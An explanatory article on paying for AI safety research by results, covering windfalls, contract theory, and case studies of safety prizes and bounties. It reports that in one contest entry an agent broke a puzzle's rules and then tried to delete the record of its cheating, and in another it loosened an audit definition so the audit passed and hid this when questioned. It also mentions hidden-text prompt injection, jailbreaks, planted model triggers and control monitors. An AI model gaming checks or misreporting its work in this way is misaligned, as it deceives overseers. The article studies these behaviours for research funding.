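# Incentive contracts for AI safety research and the windfall problem in outcome-based payments

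## How paying for safety results works, and what a windfall is

Under an outcome-based contract for AI safety research, a funder pays for a stated result and owes less, or nothing, if the researchers don't achieve it. The result might be a repaired fault in an AI model, or a working device for checking what a data centre is computing. Foundations, governments and AI companies fund most safety research in advance, through salaries and grants that don't depend on the results. Economists call payment in advance push funding and payment for results pull funding.

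The payer is the foundation, government or company that promises money for a result. The contractor is the researcher, laboratory or company that does the work and collects the money. An outcome payment is money that the payer owes only if the contractor achieves the stated result, regardless of effort.

Delaney writes in *AI safety prizes* that paying for results is attractive because the payer spends money only on work that turned out to be valuable. But a payer can receive exactly the result it asked for and still waste most of its money. Somebody may have been about to produce the result anyway, the work may have cost the contractor a small fraction of the price, or the measurement may have come out well by chance. A windfall is payment beyond what it took to obtain the result.

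### What the payer cannot see

The payer does not see how hard the contractor works, which creates a problem economists call moral hazard. In the standard model, set out in Holmstrom's *Lecture Slides* (2016), the outcome is x = e + θ, where e is the contractor's effort and θ is everything else that affects the outcome, including measurement error. The payer observes only x, so cannot tell whether a disappointing outcome is due to low effort or bad luck. The contractor also knows e, and can therefore work out θ. The contractor earns nothing extra for working harder if the payment is fixed, but receives part of the benefit if the payment rises with x.

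Safety researchers often care about the work for its own sake, but the model still applies if the payer wants more from them than they would do unprompted. Holmstrom says this about people in general in an aside, noting that they may enjoy working up to a point. By the same reasoning, if a team would do everything the payer wants on a plain salary, the model gives the payer no reason to pay by result.

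In *Contract Design With Safety Inspections*, Fallah and Jordan (2023) study a contractor who can secretly skip a costly safety step. The payer gives the contractor T, a share of the project's reward, but only if no harmful side effects appear. Skipping the step saves the contractor its cost, κ, but brings a probability α of side effects and so of losing T. The contractor therefore takes the step only if α × T is at least κ. Since T cannot exceed the whole reward, no share is large enough when side effects are sufficiently rare, and the payer must also inspect the work. For example, if the step costs $20,000 and the reward is $400,000 (invented figures), even a contractor who keeps the entire reward does better by skipping the step when the chance of side effects is below 5%.

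The payer also does not know how difficult the task is, while the contractor often does. This private information causes a problem called adverse selection. Holmstrom distinguishes adverse selection from moral hazard by whether one side already knows more when the contract is signed. In moral hazard, both sides know the same things at signing, and only later conduct is hidden.

Most research contracts suffer from both. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled the combination in 1986, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2014) summarised their model in *Jean Tirole* when it awarded Tirole the Nobel prize in economics. In the model, a firm's cost equals its underlying cost level minus its effort to save money, and the government buying from it sees only the final cost. A $200,000 bill could come from an idle team on an easy project or a diligent team on a hard one.

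If the government reimburses every dollar of cost, the firm makes no excess profit but has no reason to economise. A fixed price gives the firm every reason to economise, since it keeps what it saves. But a fixed price high enough to attract high-cost firms leaves a large profit to low-cost firms, which can claim that their costs are high too. Laffont and Tirole showed that the best payment is a lump sum plus a share of any cost overrun, with terms that depend on the cost the firm announces. The most efficient firm takes a fixed price, the others bear only part of their overruns, and every firm except the least efficient earns some excess profit. The government accepts some inefficiency because removing all of it would leave too much profit to the low-cost firms.

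Research adds a further unknown, the chance of success. *Push and Pull Funding for Social Innovation*, a preliminary draft by Sayed and Snyder (2026), models firms that privately know both their cost c and their probability of success p. If the payer offers an up-front payment R, a firm joins whenever c is below R, however poor its prospects. If the payer instead offers a reward x for success, a firm joins only when p × x exceeds c, or equivalently when c/p is below x. The reward keeps out low-cost firms that are unlikely to succeed. But it also lets firms profit from two private advantages, low cost and good prospects, while an up-front payment lets them profit only from low cost.

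### Forms of payment

A research grant pays for work on a stated question or a broad agenda, usually in advance or as reimbursement. The recipient keeps the money even if the research fails.

Under a milestone contract, the payer releases the money in instalments as the contractor reaches agreed points on the way to the target. *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026) cites the NASA programme that paid for private spacecraft this way, which let companies with little capital, including SpaceX, take part.

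An inducement prize is a lump sum for meeting a target that the payer announced beforehand. For example, the Ansari XPRIZE offered $10 million for the first private reusable spacecraft to reach an altitude of 100 km twice within two weeks. A recognition prize, such as the Nobel, instead rewards past achievement, as the Center for American Progress notes.

A bounty is a standing price per result, open to anyone who delivers, as when a software company pays outsiders for each security flaw they report. *The Case for More Pull Financing* (Dissanayake and Camps Adrogué, 2023) describes much the same structure as "payment-by-results with open access", in which the payer signs no exclusive contract and any provider who verifiably meets the requirements can collect.

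In retroactive funding, the payer waits until a project is finished and then pays according to how valuable it proved. A comment on Delaney's essay proposes a $1 billion version covering ten years. Successive juries would judge each year ten times, each time awarding $10 million to whoever had done the most that year to make things go well.

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product that does not yet exist, or to subsidise its purchase, if it meets stated technical requirements. Donors committed $1.5 billion on these terms to vaccines against pneumococcal disease. Delaney suggests a similar commitment for devices that would limit a data centre to running existing AI models, so that nobody could train new ones there.

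### The payment rule

One formula covers most of these arrangements:

**payment = fixed sum + rate × (measured outcome − baseline)**

The contractor receives the fixed sum regardless of the result. It pays for salaries and equipment during the work, and it makes the contract worth signing for someone who could not survive a failure. The rate is the price of each additional unit of outcome. In *Module 4*, lecture notes on such contracts, Georgiadis calls these two parts the salary and the bonus rate. The measured outcome is whatever the contract counts, such as the number of faults that an independent tester confirms as fixed. It is an imperfect measure of what the payer cares about. The baseline is the level of the outcome that both sides expect without the contract, and the payer pays only for the gain over it.

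Suppose a contract has a fixed sum of $100,000, a rate of $50,000 per fault and a baseline of four faults, and the contractor fixes six. The payment is $100,000 + $50,000 × (6 − 4), or $200,000. If the payer had set the baseline at five, the payment would have been $150,000. In either case, fixing a seventh fault would earn the contractor another $50,000. A baseline that both sides agree on in advance therefore affects the total payment and whether the contractor signs, but not the reward for fixing one more fault, which is set by the rate. In Holmstrom's model, the contractor keeps adding effort until the cost of a little more effort equals the extra payment it earns.

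A grant has a rate of zero. A bounty has no fixed sum and a baseline of zero. A prize has an outcome of one or zero, and its rate is the full prize money.

A linear payment rule gives steadier incentives than a single bonus for passing a target. Holmstrom's example is a salesperson with a monthly quota. Someone close to the quota works hard at the end of the month, someone who has already met it relaxes, and someone far below it gives up. A constant rate would pay all three the same amount for the next sale. Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom proved in 1987 that a linear contract is optimal when noise follows a normal distribution and the agent's aversion to risk takes a particular mathematical form. Those conditions are special, but quotas cause the same problem with any contractor who can see the score while there is still time to react to it. The best rate depends partly on the risk premium, the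 extra expected payment a contractor needs to accept an uncertain reward.

### Three kinds of windfall

A result is additional if it would not have happened without the payment, and payment for any other result is non-additional. For example, an AI company that repairs a fault because its customers are complaining will still accept payment for the repair. The counterfactual gain is the measured outcome minus what would have happened without the contract. Delaney concedes in a footnote that a prize will not necessarily have caused the winning work to happen.

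Rent is the amount by which the price exceeds the contractor's cost, where cost includes a fair return for bearing risk. It is the profit that low-cost firms make in the Laffont–Tirole model, and it comes from the contractor knowing things that the payer does not.

A luck payment is money that a contractor earns through measurement noise or outside events rather than the work. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* gives the example of oil companies, almost all of which do well when the price of oil rises. Executives whose bonuses ignore the rest of the industry are then paid for the price rise. The Nobel Prize (2016) summary of Holmström's research gives the remedy, the informativeness principle, which says that pay should depend on every outcome that carries information about what the agent did. A manager cannot move other firms' share prices, but those prices help to show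 how much of the rise in her own firm's price came from outside events. The same applies to a contractor whose pay depends on how often a model gives dangerous answers. If the frequency falls because the developer released an update for unrelated reasons, the contractor has not earned the payment, and checking similar faults outside the contract would reveal this.

These windfalls can occur separately. A researcher who happens to own the right tool might spend $10,000 repairing a fault that nobody else would have repaired for years, and receive $1 million. The result is entirely additional, and $990,000 of the payment is rent. In a second case, a payer gives $10,000 for a repair that cost $10,000, when the developer had already scheduled the same repair for the following week. The payment includes no rent, but it bought nothing additional. In a third case, a team makes a change that has no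 effect, and the model passes the test because the tester drew an unusually easy sample of questions. The payment rewards luck, even if the team's costs were ordinary and nobody else was working on the fault. Bargaining the price down reduces rent but doesn't make a result additional, and a larger test sample reduces only payments for luck.

The "Windfall Clause" is a separate idea, a pledge by AI firms to donate a large part of any extreme profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) analyses this pledge.

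### Ten model failures at a flat price

In a hypothetical example, a payer has a list of ten failures in an AI model, such as particular ways of phrasing a request that lead the model to give dangerous instructions. All ten are equally worth fixing, but six are easy to fix and four are hard. Contractors can tell which are which, but the payer cannot, so it offers the same $400,000 for each confirmed fix. Testing is perfect, so there are no luck payments.

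| | Easy failure | Hard failure |
|---|---|---|
| Number on the list | 6 | 4 |
| Cost of an attempt | $50,000 | $300,000 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 100% | 30% |
| Chance that someone fixes it anyway | 80% | 5% |
| Expected revenue from an attempt | $400,000 | $120,000 |
| Expected profit from an attempt | $350,000 | −$180,000 |

Contractors fix all six easy failures but attempt no hard ones, because the expected revenue from a hard one is $120,000 and the cost is $300,000. The payer spends 6 × $400,000, or $2.4 million. On average, 4.8 of the six fixes (80%) would have happened without the contract, so the payer gets 1.2 additional fixes at $2.0 million each.

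The rent is $350,000 per easy fix, or $2.1 million in all. The non-additional payment is $400,000 on each of 4.8 fixes, or $1.92 million. Adding these two figures gives more than the payer spent, because most of the money falls under both headings:

| | Fixes that would have happened anyway (4.8) | Additional fixes (1.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors' cost | $240,000 | $60,000 | $300,000 |
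| Rent | $1,680,000 | $420,000 | $2,100,000 |
| Total | $1,920,000 | $480,000 | $2,400,000 |

Another way to separate them is to start from the $50,000 cost of an easy fix. The payer pays eight times that, and only one fix in five is additional, so each additional fix costs the payer $50,000 × 8 × 5, or $2.0 million. If the payer could cut the price to $50,000, the rent would disappear, but each additional fix would still cost $250,000, five times what the work costs. If the payer could somehow pay only for additional fixes at the original price, each would cost $400,000.

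A payer has reason to limit the $2.1 million rent, even though it goes to AI safety contractors, who may spend it well. In the Laffont–Tirole model, governments raise money through taxes that cause economic harm, so every dollar they hand over costs society more than a dollar. A foundation that pays rent gives up other safety work it could have bought with the money.

The lost effort is harder to justify. The contract does not change the chance that the four hard failures will remain. Attempting all four would cost $1.2 million and produce 1.2 fixes on average. Each has only a 5% chance of being fixed without the contract, so at least one of those 1.2 fixes would be additional. Each additional hard fix would therefore cost at most $1.2 million, compared with the $2.0 million the payer spends on each additional easy fix. The rent alone would have paid for all four attempts, with $900,000 left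 over. Meanwhile, contractors put $240,000 worth of work into failures that someone else would have fixed.

*How Big Should a Pull Incentive Be?*, a blog post from the Center for Global Development, warns that serious innovators will not enter if the reward is too small, and that the payer wastes money if it is too large. The flat $400,000 is too small for hard failures and too large for easy ones. A hard attempt breaks even only when the price reaches $300,000 ÷ 0.3, or $1.0 million per fix, and at that price each easy fix carries a rent of $950,000. Separate prices would avoid this if the payer could tell easy failures from hard ones, but the contractors are best able to do that, and they would earn more by calling an easy failure hard.

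## When to pay by result, and what safety prizes and bounties have bought

A payer who wants the four hard failures fixed could fund attempts with grants instead of paying for results. An attempt costs $300,000 and succeeds 30% of the time, so each fix would cost the payer an average of $1.0 million in grants. Contractors would need the same amount per fix to break even under an outcome payment, and cautious ones would also want a risk premium. If the payer already knows which teams are capable, and those teams work just as hard on a grant, paying by result saves no money.

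The outcome payment does better than grants when the payer cannot tell which teams could succeed. Suppose half the teams applying for grants have no chance of fixing a hard failure and know it, but look the same as the others to the payer. The average grant then has a 15% chance of success, and each fix costs $2.0 million on average. Teams with no chance would not spend $300,000 of their own money to compete for an outcome payment, so a fix bought that way still costs $1.0 million plus the risk premium.

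### Conditions for pull funding

Delaney recommends a prize when the payer knows the target but doesn't know how to reach it or who should try. If one team is the obvious choice, Delaney would fund that team in advance.

The payer also has to be able to state in writing what counts as success. Contestants will meet the stated conditions in whatever way is easiest, so a large prize with badly chosen conditions attracts a lot of work on the wrong thing.

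A result should be much easier to check than to produce, as a mathematical proof is. Delaney thinks that in policy research, judging whether an idea is good is harder than coming up with it. A payer without technical criteria can ask a panel of experts to choose the winner, but this takes the experts' time, and contestants may learn to please the panel instead of solving the problem.

Contractors must also be able to fund their work until they are paid. A small team that stakes $300,000 on one hard failure has a 70% chance of losing all of it, even when the price is fair on average. Delaney suggests combining push and pull funding for people who are too poor or too cautious to take such a bet. In the payment rule, that means a larger fixed sum and a lower rate.

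Delaney counts the delay as an advantage for some payers. A donor whose investments are growing quickly can keep the money invested until someone wins, and might more than double it in the meantime. A reader of Delaney's essay objected that this works only if the donor expects a higher return than the contestants do. If everyone can double their money in a year, a contestant values £1 million today as much as £2 million in a year, and will want twice the prize for waiting. Delaney also expects that advanced AI systems could later help judge the entries, which would save expert time that grant applications now take.

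### Which fields meet the conditions

Delaney thinks the most promising field is hardware for verifying what AI chips are computing. Certain devices would clearly be useful, and a payer can describe them in technical detail. A payer could commit to buying devices that limit a data centre to running existing models, and could also offer a prize for a working prototype that meets set standards of cost and quality. Delaney sees similar opportunities in hardware security, in cybersecurity and in zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a data centre prove something about its computations without revealing the data. Financing is likely to be the difficulty, because a team building a prototype has to pay for engineers and parts long before it can win anything.

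AI control is research on keeping a model from doing damage even if the model is trying to. Delaney places it between hardware and alignment in how objectively a payer can check results. In one possible contest, teams would build a supervisor from a weak model to flag malicious actions by a stronger one. The payer would set a minimum reliability and a maximum computing budget.

Some problems in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, are also easy to check. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran a $50,000 competition to find a trigger hidden in a model. They had planted the trigger themselves, so they could recognise a correct answer immediately. Delaney worries that the field may change direction within a year and leave a prize attached to an abandoned method. Researchers have already lost interest in sparse autoencoders, a once-popular tool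 for breaking a model's internal activity into readable parts.

Delaney doubts that anyone can describe a solution to alignment, or even to a narrow part of it, in enough detail for a technical prize. The alternatives rely on judgement. A panel of safety researchers with diverse views could award a grand prize once they agreed with high certainty that alignment was solved. But Delaney expects progress to come in many small steps, which a single prize at the end would reward badly. A yearly prize for the best paper would reward smaller steps, but it would take up the judges' time. Delaney thinks policy work is probably unsuitable for prizes, because people disagree too much about what a good project looks like.

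### The case for billions, and the objections

Delaney suggests that the grand prize for alignment might be worth billions of dollars. A prize that large could ease the financing problem, since investors might pay a promising team's costs in return for a share of the winnings, much as they fund start-ups. It could also attract engineers and company founders who have never worked on AI safety.

In 2022, the research organisation Rethink Priorities roughly estimated how much work such a prize would attract. The author started from the Millennium Prizes, which offer $1 million for each of seven mathematics problems, and guessed that they had attracted 7 million hours of research over about 20 years. In the middle scenario, an alignment prize would attract a fortieth of that, or 175,000 hours. A $1 billion prize would then cost about $5,700 per hour of research. If a $100 million prize attracted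 the same effort, which the author thought fairly likely, it would cost $570 per hour.

The author spent about 16 hours on the investigation and later doubted that the Millennium Prizes were a fair comparison, because mathematicians gain so much prestige from solving one. The estimate still shows how much the result depends on how many people take part. The author also noted that a high price per hour would be acceptable if the question was worth $1 billion and somebody answered it. Finding such a question was harder, since alignment researchers did not agree on which ones mattered most.

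Contestants for a single prize also duplicate each other's work. Suppose two teams each spend $300,000 on the same hard failure, each with an independent 30% chance of fixing it, and the payer rewards only one of them. Adding the second team raises the chance of a fix from 30% to 51%, but it also raises the average cost per fix from $1.0 million to about $1.18 million. If a coin toss decides the winner when both succeed, each team has a 25.5% chance of collecting, so the payer would have to offer about $1.18 million for both to expect to recover their costs. The extra 18% may be worth paying if the fix is urgent.

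Prizes also encourage secrecy, which makes the duplication worse, because a team that publishes its early results, tools or failed approaches helps its rivals. Delaney recommends intermediate prizes for partial results, on condition that the winners share those results. ARC Prize (2026), a competition in AI capability rather than safety, does this. Its organisers awarded a first milestone prize of $37,500 for the best open-source entries submitted by 30 June 2026, while the main competition was still running.

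A prize may also pull researchers away from more important work. Rethink Priorities quotes a staff member who thought many of the contestants would have to be people not already doing alignment research, because otherwise the prize would only move existing researchers towards its own question. The same person doubted that the people who care most about the money would be the best researchers, since those with established careers in computer science already earn well and give up a lot by switching.

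Austin, a commenter on Delaney's essay, likes prizes but thinks their supporters overrate the money and underrate the work of finding entrants. He says organisers should approach promising people directly, make it easy to take part and give fast feedback. He thinks the book review contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten is very good at finding talented writers, but he found the foundation Open Philanthropy's essay prizes disappointing, even though they paid much more.

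### A grant programme for comparison

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project, a grant programme for alignment research, in July 2025. It began with over £15 million, and later contributions raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the programme received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, at an average of about £450,000 each. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists individual grants ranging from £50,000 to £1 million.

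The institute pays monthly in arrears, once a team has submitted a report on its milestones. UK AISI's *How to apply* allows one payment in advance, only in exceptional circumstances. At the end of the project, each team submits an evaluation report, and the institute assesses whether the project met all the agreed outcomes.

The institute makes monthly payments if the team submits its reports, and it sets no price on a finding, so these terms only slightly resemble a milestone contract. A team whose idea is wrong can still cover its salaries. It has to finance about a month of work, rather than the whole project as a prize contestant would.

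In exchange, the institute had to choose the teams beforehand. Staff assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and team quality. Shortlisted applicants then spent four weeks improving their proposals with a research sponsor before expert reviewers examined the proposals again. A prize would have avoided most of this work but would have required the payer to judge finished research instead. Applications are now closed, and the institute does not expect to run a similar programme in 2026, though it plans other academic grants.

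### Two prizes for alignment theory

The AI Alignment Prize ran for four rounds between 2017 and 2019. Entrants sent in articles about alignment, and the organisers gave money to the ones they thought best. For the first round they had planned to award $5,000. They received over 40 entries and were impressed enough to pay $15,000 to six winners, as Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, in *From Announcement*, reported. The history of the prize in *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* gives these figures:

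| Round | Entries | Winners | Prize money | Prize money per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 6 | $15,000 | $375 |
| 2 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The rounds add up to $60,000, although the same history gives a total of $50,000. Entries fell by three quarters while the money per entry rose fivefold, so a better chance of winning was not enough to keep people entering.

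In the last round, the two first prizes of $7,500 went to Alexander Turner, for a method of penalising an AI system's side effects, and to Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, for a series on agents that are part of the world they reason about. *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2019) also announced that the prize was closing because participation kept falling. In the discussion, one organiser wrote that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000. Prestige was a stronger incentive, but it declined as the number of entries fell. One contestant, who had felt discouraged in the second round, suggested that newcomers had given up after seeing how polished the winning entries were.

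The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit unconnected with ARC Prize, ran a better funded contest in early 2022. It sought ways to train a model to answer honestly when it has learned the answer, a problem the centre calls eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Entrants could win without solving the whole problem. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any training strategy that survived every counterexample the centre had described so far. The top prize of $50,000 was for a proposal that the centre had not considered and that either seemed sufficiently promising or required a new idea to defeat.

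This rule made a vague theoretical problem easier to judge, because the judges could look for one case in which a proposal failed. The centre still kept the final decision and admitted that the rules were not fully precise. If several people sent in similar ideas, it could publish the idea with a counterexample that later entrants had to address. This limited repeat payments for the same idea and let contestants learn from each other during the contest. The centre also offered to comment on rough outlines, the kind of fast feedback that Austin recommends.

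In the first round, the judges evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and gave $70,000 to eight of them, according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. By the end of the contest, the Alignment Research Center had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000, but nobody had won the $50,000 prize.

The contest did not solve ELK. The centre's later work on the problem included a paper on how to formalise the presumption that quantities are independent, an open question that had become central to its approach. But the centre had said from the start that a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. Some of the money was therefore closer to a training subsidy than to a payment for results, and counting only usable solutions would undervalue the contest.

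### Two contests for finding failures

Language models usually improve with more parameters, training data and computing power. The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 to 2023 offered money for exceptions, tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. In one such task, Memo Trap, the model has to end a famous saying with an unexpected word, and larger models are more likely to give the familiar ending from memory.

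*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes how the organisers checked entries. Each entrant submitted at least 300 test questions with answers, results on OpenAI's GPT-3 models, and an argument for why the task was important. The organisers then ran the questions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win with a task that only exploited a quirk of GPT-3. Paid workers also checked a sample of the answers. Without this check, an entrant could have made performance appear to fall as models got larger by labelling wrong answers as correct.

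The organisers offered up to ten third prizes of $5,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and a grand prize of $100,000, a total of $250,000. They received 99 submissions over two rounds and awarded 11 third prizes, totalling $55,000. They withheld the larger prizes because no entrant had shown convincingly enough that the failure would have serious real-world consequences. With tiered prizes, the organisers avoided paying top prices for modest findings, and 78% of the pool remained unspent.

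Several of the winning trends soon reversed. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained with about five times as much computing power as any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance fell throughout on only four tasks, fell and then recovered on six, and rose throughout on one. Adding a single worked example to the prompt made the declines on those four tasks level off or turn upwards.

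Wei and colleagues warn that the tasks were not solved, since the largest model often did no better than the smallest. McKenzie and colleagues later found mixed results for GPT-4 too. It did nearly perfectly on some of the tasks but worse than chance on Memo Trap.

The winners had earned their money under the rules. Most of the trends had appeared in several families of models, so the prizes did not simply reward lucky results from noisy measurements. But a payer who hoped to learn how future models would fail got less than the original graphs suggested. Testing on the private models guarded against quirks of one developer's models, but not against trends changing at a larger scale. The tasks were still useful. The organisers published them, Wei and colleagues used them to study when trends reverse, and OpenAI included one in its GPT-4 report.

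In August and September 2025, Palisade Research ran a cheaper contest for examples of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) lists eight criteria, including plausibility, novelty and "viral potential", the last because the organisers wanted to raise public awareness. Each entrant submitted a prompt and a sealed computing environment. The organisers ran an agent based on OpenAI's o3 model in that environment, used a language model to screen records of the agent's actions, and chose the winners themselves.

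They received 295 submissions and made nine awards totaling $3,750: one of $1,000, three of $500 and five of $250. In the top entry, the agent had to solve a puzzle without writing a program. It wrote one anyway, and when the game recorded the cheating, the agent tried to delete the record. In another winning entry, an agent auditing financial transactions loosened the definition of a suspicious transaction, which helped the audit pass, and did not mention this when questioned.

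Turtayev and colleagues point out that entrants could keep revising a submission until it met the criteria, so the winning cases show that this behaviour is possible but not how often it would occur in ordinary use. The organisers did not test variations of the prompts, but they released the submissions as a public dataset so that others could.

| Contest | Entries | Awards | Money paid | Money per entry |
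|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize (four rounds) | 99 | 17 | $60,000 | $606 |
| ELK prize | 197 | 56 | $274,000 | $1,391 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | 99 | 11 | $55,000 | $556 |
| Misalignment Bounty | 295 | 9 | $3,750 | $13 |

The contest with the least money drew the most entries. This only weakly supports Austin's view, because the contests asked for different amounts of work and far more people were interested in AI in 2025 than in 2018. Ease of checking probably mattered too, since it determines how many entries the organisers can handle. In ARC Prize's 2025 competition, where a computer scored the answers, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

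### Bounties run by AI companies

OpenAI has paid outsiders for reports of security flaws since April 2023 and had rewarded 409 of them by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That month it added a Safety Bug Bounty for harms that may not count as security flaws, such as hidden text that tricks an AI agent into leaking its user's data. Under OpenAI's published terms (2026), a report of such an attack qualifies only if the behaviour recurs at least half the time. The company does not pay for general "jailbreaks", which get a model to break its content rules, unless the report demonstrates a real effect on safety. It pays at most $7,500, for a serious and consistently reproducible problem reported with recommended remedies, according to *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

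The reproducibility rule reduces payments for luck. If a model misbehaves once in twenty attempts, a patient tester can always record one example, but cannot make the failure happen half the time. But the company also loses information about rare failures, some of which could be serious.

OpenAI runs private bounty programmes for biological risks, and earlier ones covered its ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 models. In April 2026, its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to completely defeat a fixed set of biosafety tests, and smaller discretionary awards for partial success. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into a continuing programme, extended it to GPT-5.6 and raised the reward to $50,000. Participants have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

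Delaney considers public prizes a poor fit for sensitive subjects. A private bounty avoids that problem, but its confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to tell what the company has bought. The higher price is worthwhile if it attracts better testers or more effort, but anyone who would have done the same work for $25,000 receives another $25,000 in rent.

These bounties pay for finding a fault, and the company still has to repair it. The payer in the ten-failure example is buying confirmed repairs, which may cost far more and take much longer to check.

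### Would the work have happened anyway?

None of these schemes appears to have measured what its entrants would have done without it. Rethink Priorities noticed the gap in 2022 and suggested surveying experts about how well earlier safety prizes had worked.

Some of the payments certainly rewarded work that would have been done without them. When the Alignment Research Center announced its contest, it gave $11,000 to four people for proposals they had already made. The contest could not have caused that work, though the awards may have encouraged others to enter. It is less clear whether the Inverse Scaling Prize paid for work that would have been done anyway. McKenzie and colleagues collected many similar findings, both earlier and concurrent, by researchers who were not competing, on subjects from common misconceptions to computer code. Somebody might therefore have found a few of the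 11 winning tasks without the prize, but nobody knows how many or how much later.

The most direct evidence comes from comments on the last round of the AI Alignment Prize. One researcher wrote that, without the prize, an essay on a new research agenda would probably have appeared much later or not at all. Another considered doing extra work to compete but did none. A third thought the later rounds had mostly rewarded established people for work they would have done anyway, though another reader defended such payments as a way to change expectations over a longer period.

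A winner from the third round said he had thought about his idea for five to ten hours a week over several months, alongside other research and coursework. He developed it for an application to an AI research centre, then extended it as his final project in a statistics course. Both gave him a reason to do the work without a prize, so most of the award probably paid for work he would have done anyway.

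The commenters were a small, self-selected group, so we cannot tell from their accounts what share of the $60,000 paid for work that would not have been done otherwise. One of the organisers changed his mind after reading them, concluding that rewarding the best work was probably not the best use of the money and that a flat subsidy for study and mentoring might bring more new people into the field.

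## Choosing and checking the outcome

The ten-failure example assumed perfect testing. A real payer has to decide what counts as a fixed failure and who will confirm it. The payer ultimately wants less harm from AI, but nobody can measure that in time to settle a contract, so payment has to depend on a proxy.

### What a contract can pay for

| Outcome | Link to lower risk | Noise | How contractors can game it |
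|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Often weak | A few points on a few hundred questions | Train on similar questions, or use a larger model |
| Verified fix | Direct, but for one failure only | Low if the tester tries many variations | Patch only the wording on the list |
| Vulnerability found | None until someone repairs it | Low if the failure recurs reliably | Split one weakness into several reports |
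| Proof | Strong if its assumptions hold in practice | Almost none | Prove an easier statement |
| Adoption by a developer | Strong if the technique works | High, since one business decision can settle it | Arrange a token adoption |
| Panel's judgement | As good as the panel | High if judges disagree | Write to please the judges |

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. It is cheap to run, but the score may be a poor measure of danger. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, found that 79% of them record only whether a model passes or fails, not how severe a failure would be. A contract tied to such a score can pay as much for preventing a rude reply as for preventing a reply that helps someone make a weapon.

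A verified fix removes a known danger, so it is closer to what the payer wants. Confirmation that a fix works is worth more if the tester tried hard to make the model fail again. If the model still gives dangerous instructions in one attempt out of fifty, a test of 100 attempts will find no failure 13% of the time.

Software can check every step of a formal proof, so there is little to dispute about whether the proof is valid. The weak point is the statement the contractor chose to prove. For example, a proof about a simplified description of a chip does not rule out faults that the description omits.

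When a developer adopts a technique, it shows that somebody with a product to protect thinks the technique is worth using. But developers have the most reason to adopt techniques that also improve their products, and they would probably have adopted many of those without the contract. A panel can take both points into account, but contestants can't predict its decision.

### Work that nobody measures

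A team that repairs listed failures also does work the payer can't easily score, such as reporting new dangers it notices. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens to such work when the payer rewards only measurable tasks.

Suppose the team spends t₁ hours on the list and t₂ hours on unmeasured work. The payer pays a rate α for each hour's worth of progress on the list, and the cost of working, C, depends only on the total number of hours. The team then chooses its hours to maximise

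**α × t₁ − C(t₁ + t₂)**

An hour of work is equally demanding on either task, but the team earns α only for hours spent on the list. Any positive rate therefore leads the team to put all its effort into the list.

A team on a plain salary (α = 0) will still work as many hours as it enjoys, and has no reason not to divide them as the payer asks. If progress on the list is worth little without the unmeasured work, the salary is better for the payer than any outcome payment. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this argument to explain why some jobs pay fixed wages even though good measures of output exist and people respond strongly to bonuses.

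Tasks usually compete only in part, since a team can work longer hours or hire. Let B₁ and B₂ be the value to the payer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. Let d be the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. The best rate is

**α = (B₁ − d × B₂) ÷ (1 + k)**

where k grows with the noise in the measure and with the contractor's dislike of risk. For example, suppose an extra unit of effort is worth $100,000 on the list and $150,000 on unmeasured work, and each unit on the list displaces half a unit elsewhere. Even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk, so that k is zero, the best rate is $100,000 − 0.5 × $150,000, or $25,000. If d were 0.8, the best rate would be negative, and the payer should not reward the list at all.

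One remedy is to pay one team for each fix and another team a salary to look for new dangers, so that neither team has to choose between the two jobs.

### Effort that moves only the measure

A measure can also fail on a single task, when a contractor can raise the score without achieving what the payer wants. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, extends an argument he first made in 1992. He describes every performance measure by its risk, meaning noise, and its distortion.

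Suppose a contractor can do two things about a failure. It can train the model on the kinds of question the test uses, in amount a₁, or it can repair the cause, in amount a₂. The value to the payer, V, and the measured score, P, are

**V = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂**

**P = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ + noise**

The f's measure how much each activity helps the payer, and the g's measure how much it raises the score, P. If each activity costs the contractor half the square of its level, and the pay is b for each point of P, the contractor chooses a₁ = b × g₁ and a₂ = b × g₂. Neither choice depends on the f's, so the contractor divides its effort only according to how much each activity raises the score.

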